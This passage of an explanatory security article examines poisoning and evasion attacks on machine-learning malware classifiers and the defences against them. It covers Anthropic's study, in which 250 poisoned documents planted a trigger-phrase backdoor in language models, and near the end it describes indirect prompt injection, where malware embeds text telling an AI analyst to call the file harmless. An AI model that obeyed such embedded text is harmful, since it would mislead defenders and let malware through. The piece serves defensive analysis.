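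The results on the real VirusTotal were less alarming. The changes cut the average number of engines that flagged a malicious file from 52 to 29, but dataset builders commonly treat about ten detections as enough, so the malware would still have been labelled malicious. Making harmless files look malicious worked much better, raising average detections from 0 to 26. The experiments also assume that the victim collects the poisoned files and trusts their labels. Yang and colleagues recommend that vendors record where each file came from, limit near-identical copies and examine disputed files more closely. Deep Instinct's annotators might do some of this, which would protect the model from poisoning in a way that disconnecting the data centre cannot.

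*RAMP* (2026) describes clean-label backdoors as stealthier than attacks that falsify labels but substantially harder to carry out. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) identifies retraining on external or crowdsourced feeds as the point where an attacker can introduce them.

### How many files an attacker needs

The percentages in these experiments refer to the whole training set. For a vendor with 100 million files, 0.1% is 100,000. If half a million new malicious files appear in a day, 0.1% of that day's files is only 500, which a script could easily upload. If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned files rather than their number, a large training set is a real defence.

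The number of poisoned files may matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

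This finding only partly applies to malware classifiers. It undermines the assumption that more clean data automatically dilutes the poison, and Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when fine-tuning finished models. But their attacker wrote both the trigger and the desired response, which is like being able to choose a file's label. Severi and colleagues kept their Windows training set at one size, so we can't tell from their results whether the number or the share of poisoned files mattered. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. That might help a vendor that updates an existing model, but probably not one that retrains from scratch on an archive that still contains the poison.

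In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to his samples before the defender inspects them. It also warns defenders about being caught unaware by attacks "they thought were impossible", a risk that Caspi's position carries.

### Has it happened?

There is no publicly documented case of an attacker poisoning a commercial machine-learning malware classifier. Despite its title, AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports no effect on any vendor's model. It records that McAfee's researchers noticed a surge of ransomware samples on a sharing platform and traced them to a tool that produces mutated copies of a file. Some of the copies couldn't run.

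The closest case is an attack on Microsoft in 2013. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that on 7 March the company's antivirus product began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took eight hours to correct them. The day before, someone had fed its automated systems hundreds of clean files that contained fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns. According to the conference slides *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), the attacker had submitted about 300 such files to VirusTotal through the anonymity network Tor. Many vendors passed the files on and wrote detections for them.

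The Microsoft system that failed sorted files automatically and generated signatures, and neither account says that the attack corrupted a trained model. The incident is still strong evidence against Caspi's reasoning, because the attacker did not need to break into Microsoft's network. The company's collection process brought the files in.

Other antivirus companies had seen how easily a wrong label spreads. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, describes a test that Kaspersky publicised in 2010, in which a German magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 companies had declared them dangerous. The head of the Russian firm Dr.Web described a similar experiment with similar results. Agreement among many engines is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since some may be copying others. Former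 employees told Reuters in 2015 that Kaspersky had later deliberately tricked its rivals. Kaspersky denied it and said, according to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky accused of sabotage to harm competitors*, that an unknown party had manipulated Kaspersky's own product in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

The lack of known poisoning attacks on machine-learning products may mean that criminals don't bother with them, since evasion takes less effort and works faster. But some attacks may also have succeeded without being noticed. Microsoft found out it had been attacked because its customers' printer software stopped working, whereas a backdoor that let one family of malware through would look like an ordinary missed detection.

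## How vendors should harden their models, and the claim of immunity

In September 2019, Deep Instinct conceded in *Beating the Bullet* that AI products are "not immune" and told vendors that their algorithms must be "regularly challenged against sophisticated malicious algorithms". In August 2022, Caspi told CIO Influence that his company's product had "proven to be immune" to adversarial attacks, and he credited its "purpose-built neural networks".

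Caspi may not have written the 2019 concession. Blumberg Capital credits the unsigned essay to him but reproduces only its opening lines. The shorter versions in Dark Reading and SC Media carry his name but leave out the passage about attacks on AI. The Dark Reading version refers readers at the end to the full article, so he presumably approved of the longer text. Still, it is safer to treat the concession as the company's position than as his own words.

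The company was still making similar concessions in January 2021. Help Net Security's *The fight to stymie adversarial machine learning is on*, an unsigned article promoting Deep Instinct's work, warned that machine-learning models, "including deep learning models", are open to exploits. It gave the example of the Emotet malware, whose developers had added harmless code that never ran to their files so that the benign features would outweigh the malicious ones. That July, Deep Instinct (2021) announced "increased resilience" against adversarial attacks, which is a weaker claim than immunity, but gave no test results for it.

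Caspi's 2022 interview has the same problem. He claimed immunity but also said the endpoint product has extra layers of dynamic and behavioural analysis, partly to "better protect against ML evasion and poisoning techniques". Those layers are a sensible precaution only if attackers can sometimes fool the neural network.

### What "proven" could rest on

By August 2022, Deep Instinct could cite two outside tests. In the first, in spring 2021, the British firm SE Labs ran 75 malware downloads and 25 targeted attacks against the product. Deep Instinct (2021) reported that the product stopped all 100 and raised no false alarms. These were realistic attacks on Windows computers, but the company did not mention any designed to fool a classifier.

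The second test is more relevant. In 2022, Deep Instinct invited the security firm Unit 221B to test its product. The product stopped all 437 attacks that used previously unknown malware, according to TechHQ. Unit 221B also built custom attacks, and Deep Instinct (2022) reported that the product stopped 96.4% of these and 99.78% of all attacks combined. These percentages are consistent with 28 custom attacks, of which one got through, since 27 out of 28 is 96.4% and 464 out of 465 is 99.78%. That is a good result, but a sample of 28 is small enough to be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 18%.

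In Deep Instinct's *Q&A with Unit 221B CEO Lance James* (2022), James says his team designed the custom attacks to get around the product's engine. But neither he nor the company's announcement mentions gradients, substitute models or repeatedly altering a file in response to the product's verdicts. The test also covered behavioural analysis, network analysis and signatures, so its results can't be credited to the neural network alone. James himself says that "there isn't a vendor that is successful in stopping ALL threats".

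The history of defensive distillation shows why a defence must be tested against attacks designed to defeat it. Papernot and colleagues proposed the method in 2015. The defender trains one network, records its probabilities for each possible answer, and trains a second network on those probabilities instead of the plain labels. A setting called the temperature softens the probabilities during training. When the defender returns it to normal, the second network's answers become so confident that small changes to an input barely move them, and the gradient almost vanishes. In tests on a network that read handwritten digits, the success rate of an existing attack fell from about 95% to under 0.5%.

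In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence. Their attacks used the raw scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities, where the gradient was still useful, and succeeded every time. Biggio's group had already seen the same thing on a smaller scale, when its neural networks seemed secure only because the search for an evasive file had got stuck.

In a convincing test of Caspi's claim, a skilled team would get a copy of the product, a description of its defences and unlimited queries, then report how many files got through. Deep Instinct's researchers knew how to run such a test. Kaspersky has published an article in which its staff attack the company's own anti-malware neural networks and check how well existing defences work, which is close to what *Beating the Bullet* recommended. No comparable published test supports the word "proven".

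"Immune" is also an odd standard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks and mitigations from the US standards agency NIST, treats robustness as a question of risk, meaning how exposed a system is to an attack and how much harm would follow. It also warns that widely used mitigations have limitations.

### Cylance's patch and CERT's advice

Cylance learned of Skylight's bypass on 18 July 2019 and released a patch by 21 July. According to the CERT Coordination Center, the patch made three changes. Cylance added checks to the parser, the part of the product that reads a file, to detect attempts to manipulate features. It changed the model to detect when certain features had too much weight. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

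Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar attacks harder, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features. It based this prediction mainly on attacks on neural networks that recognise faces or road scenes, not on a test of the patch.

It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with public attack toolkits such as CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. It also advised customers to add checks elsewhere, for example on their email servers or web proxies, so that if a file fools one product, another may still examine it.

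The advice on testing agrees with *Beating the Bullet*. The advice on layers is harder to reconcile with it, since the essay urged customers to consolidate their security products. Consolidation saves money and reduces alerts, but leaves an attacker with fewer independent systems to fool. One product can contain several layers, as Deep Instinct's does, but an attacker with a copy can test a file against all the layers that run locally.

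### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct way to act on the 2019 advice. The vendor attacks its own model, adds the successful files to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. In mathematical form, it looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in \Omega(x_i)} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is a training file, y_i is its correct label, and Ω(x_i) is the set of altered versions an attacker could make without breaking the file. The loss L is large when the model f_θ gets the label wrong. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the altered version with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the vendor's search for weights that keep the average loss low on those worst-case versions.

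In the earlier example, eleven additions got a malicious file past the classifier. If a vendor trains the model on the altered file, labelled malicious, those additions count less as signs that a file is safe, and the attacker has to find others. No vendor can try every possible alteration, so the training covers only the kinds of attack the vendor thought to run.

Running the attacks also takes a lot of computing time. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) left adversarial training out of *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, for this reason. The fastest method they found in earlier work on raw-byte networks took 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest took months. Their training set was twice as large. Deep Instinct has said that it trains on hundreds of millions of files, so it would probably have to attack only a sample of them.

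Adversarial training requires far fewer resources with prepared features and simpler models. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) used 1,033 attacked files to train models based on decision trees. About 95% of attacks then failed, up from 73.5–81% without the defence, and ordinary detection did not get worse. However, the training and test attacks came from the same toolkit, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker who invents a new method.

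### Limiting what additions can achieve

A vendor can also choose a model that gives the attacker less to work with. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, a study from Biggio's group, did this for DREBIN, the Android detector whose data Grosse and colleagues later used to train their networks. DREBIN computes a linear score,

$$f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$$

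where each entry of x is 1 if the app has a certain feature and 0 if it does not, w holds the weights, and b is a constant. The app counts as malware if the score is 0 or more. Ordinary training may give a few features very large weights, so an attacker who finds them needs only a few changes. Demontis and colleagues limited the size of the weights, which forces the classifier to spread its judgement over many features.

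In the earlier example, a file that scored +5 needed six additions if the attacker knew which ones counted most, and 51 if he picked only weak ones. Spreading the weight makes every addition weak, so he needs 51 however well he knows the model. Demontis and colleagues report that their method lowered detection only slightly when nobody was attacking. But 51 additions may be little harder to make than six, since a script can paste in hundreds of text strings. The defence works best against an attacker who wants to leave few traces or can change only a few features.

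With a monotone model, an attacker gains nothing by adding content to a file. If x′ has at least as much of every feature as x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x). In a linear model, this requires that no feature have a negative weight. The file that scores +5 therefore scores at least +5 after any number of additions.

However, a monotone model can't use evidence that a file is harmless. In the first toy example, office menu text lowered a file's score, which helped ransomware but also the classifier's recognition of genuine office software. A monotone model has to ignore that text, so it is more likely to confuse the two.

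The guarantee also depends on the features. Many EMBER features are proportions, such as the share of a file's text taken up by a certain character, and an attacker can lower one proportion by adding more of something else. Gimenez and colleagues therefore picked 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of functions a program imports. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. The table gives some of their results. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

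| Features | Defence | Model | AUC | Detected files that survived every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | none | random forest | 96.2% | 81% |
| EMBER | none | gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 75% |
| EMBER | monotone model | gradient-boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER | features that attacks can lower removed | random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen features | none | random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
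| 40 chosen features | monotone model | gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |

The monotone model on the chosen features resisted every attack but was poor at detecting ordinary malware. Most of the gain in robustness came from the choice of features, since an ordinary random forest on the same 40 was nearly as robust and detected far more malware. The best compromise kept the EMBER features except those that an example attack had lowered. The random forest's AUC fell by one percentage point, and none of the attacks worked. This is close to the third part of Cylance's patch, but the researchers again drew the example attacks and the test attacks from the same toolkit.

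They also built a neural network that learns to combine fragile features into sturdier ones. For example, malware can replace one system function with an equivalent one. This lowers the first function's count and raises the second's, but their sum stays the same. The network had an AUC of 93% and resisted 96% of attacks. Adding adversarial training raised its resistance to 100% but cut its AUC to 85.5%.

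### How raw-byte networks compare

The *EXE-Bench* comparison is the best recent evidence on whether networks that learn from raw files are naturally more robust, as Caspi has argued. Ponte and colleagues trained every detector on the same roughly 600,000 files, then attacked them with methods ranging from overwriting an unused header to inserting megabytes of content from harmless programs. They scored each detector's robustness from 0 to 1, based on how much malware it still caught as the changes grew.

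Decision trees using EMBER's hand-made features scored highest, at 0.80. MalConv, the raw-byte network that Kolosnjaji and colleagues had attacked in 2018, scored 0.18, although it had been about as accurate as the trees on unaltered files. A network that read programs as greyscale images scored 0.01 and failed even against the weakest attacks. Ponte and colleagues concluded that expert knowledge still makes a large difference in this field.

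One raw-byte network, BBDnn, scored 0.79, so deep learning doesn't necessarily do badly. But BBDnn reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and the researchers suspect that much of the inserted content fell outside that window. An attacker who knew this could try to put the changes inside the window.

The comparison included "certified" defences, which guarantee mathematically that no change below a certain size will alter the verdict. Some of these divide a file into chunks, classify each one and take a majority vote. They lowered BBDnn's score to between 0.45 and 0.58, probably because chunks of inserted harmless code were counted as votes for "benign". Attackers can make large changes because nobody checks a program's bytes to see whether it has grown, so a guarantee against small changes is of limited use.

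These results are evidence against the idea that a network becomes robust just by learning from raw data. They may not apply to Deep Instinct's network, though, because Ponte and colleagues limit their conclusion to training sets of about the size they used, and Deep Instinct's is hundreds of times larger.

### Signatures and behavioural layers

Keeping older methods alongside the model, as the CERT Coordination Center advised, helps under some conditions. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer detector, described in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. It first checks a file against 236 signature rules, then scores its static features with decision trees, and finally runs it in an emulator, where a neural network classifies its behaviour. The researchers attacked the detector with altered versions of 700 malicious files.

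In the most robust version of the system, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know the rules, but only about 25% when the attacker knew them and could avoid triggering them. Vendors often store signatures on the customer's machine, where an attacker may be able to extract them. Vendors can at least replace a rule faster than they can retrain a model.

Caspi emphasised the behavioural layer, but it added little. It helped only when the researchers trained it on all the available data, and in one version of the system it caught almost nothing that had got past the first two layers. The researchers didn't attack this layer directly, so a determined attacker might do even better. However, Deep Instinct's behavioural analysis monitors programs on the customer's real machine, which may reveal more than an emulator does.

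Layers also slow down scanning. The most robust version needed at least four seconds per file on average, because it sent most harmless programs through the emulator. Deep Instinct advertises a verdict in under 20 milliseconds, before the file runs. It can meet that speed only by relying on the static model for the first decision, which leaves behavioural analysis to catch malware that has already started running.

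### Language models as analysts

Deep Instinct has since added a language model called DIANNA, which it describes as a "GenAI companion" that explains the threats its product has blocked. A tool like this can save an analyst hours of reading code, but it can also give an attacker a new target. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is analysing as text, so it may treat text in the material as instructions.

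A malware author can exploit this by putting a sentence in the file that tells the model to call it harmless. Vassilev and colleagues class this attack, indirect prompt injection, as a threat to generative AI. They list evasion separately under predictive AI, which includes malware classifiers. A product that combines a classifier with a language model therefore has to defend against both. The new attack also takes less skill, since the attacker can write instructions in plain English instead of calculating gradients.

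Security researchers have found such text in real malware samples. In June 2025, the security company Check Point reported a prototype whose embedded instructions failed to fool the language models the company tested. No known case involves DIANNA.

The damage from a successful injection depends on what the vendor lets the language model decide. If the model only explains files that the classifier has already blocked, the injection doesn't let the malware run. But the explanation could still persuade an analyst that the block was a false alarm, and he might release the file.
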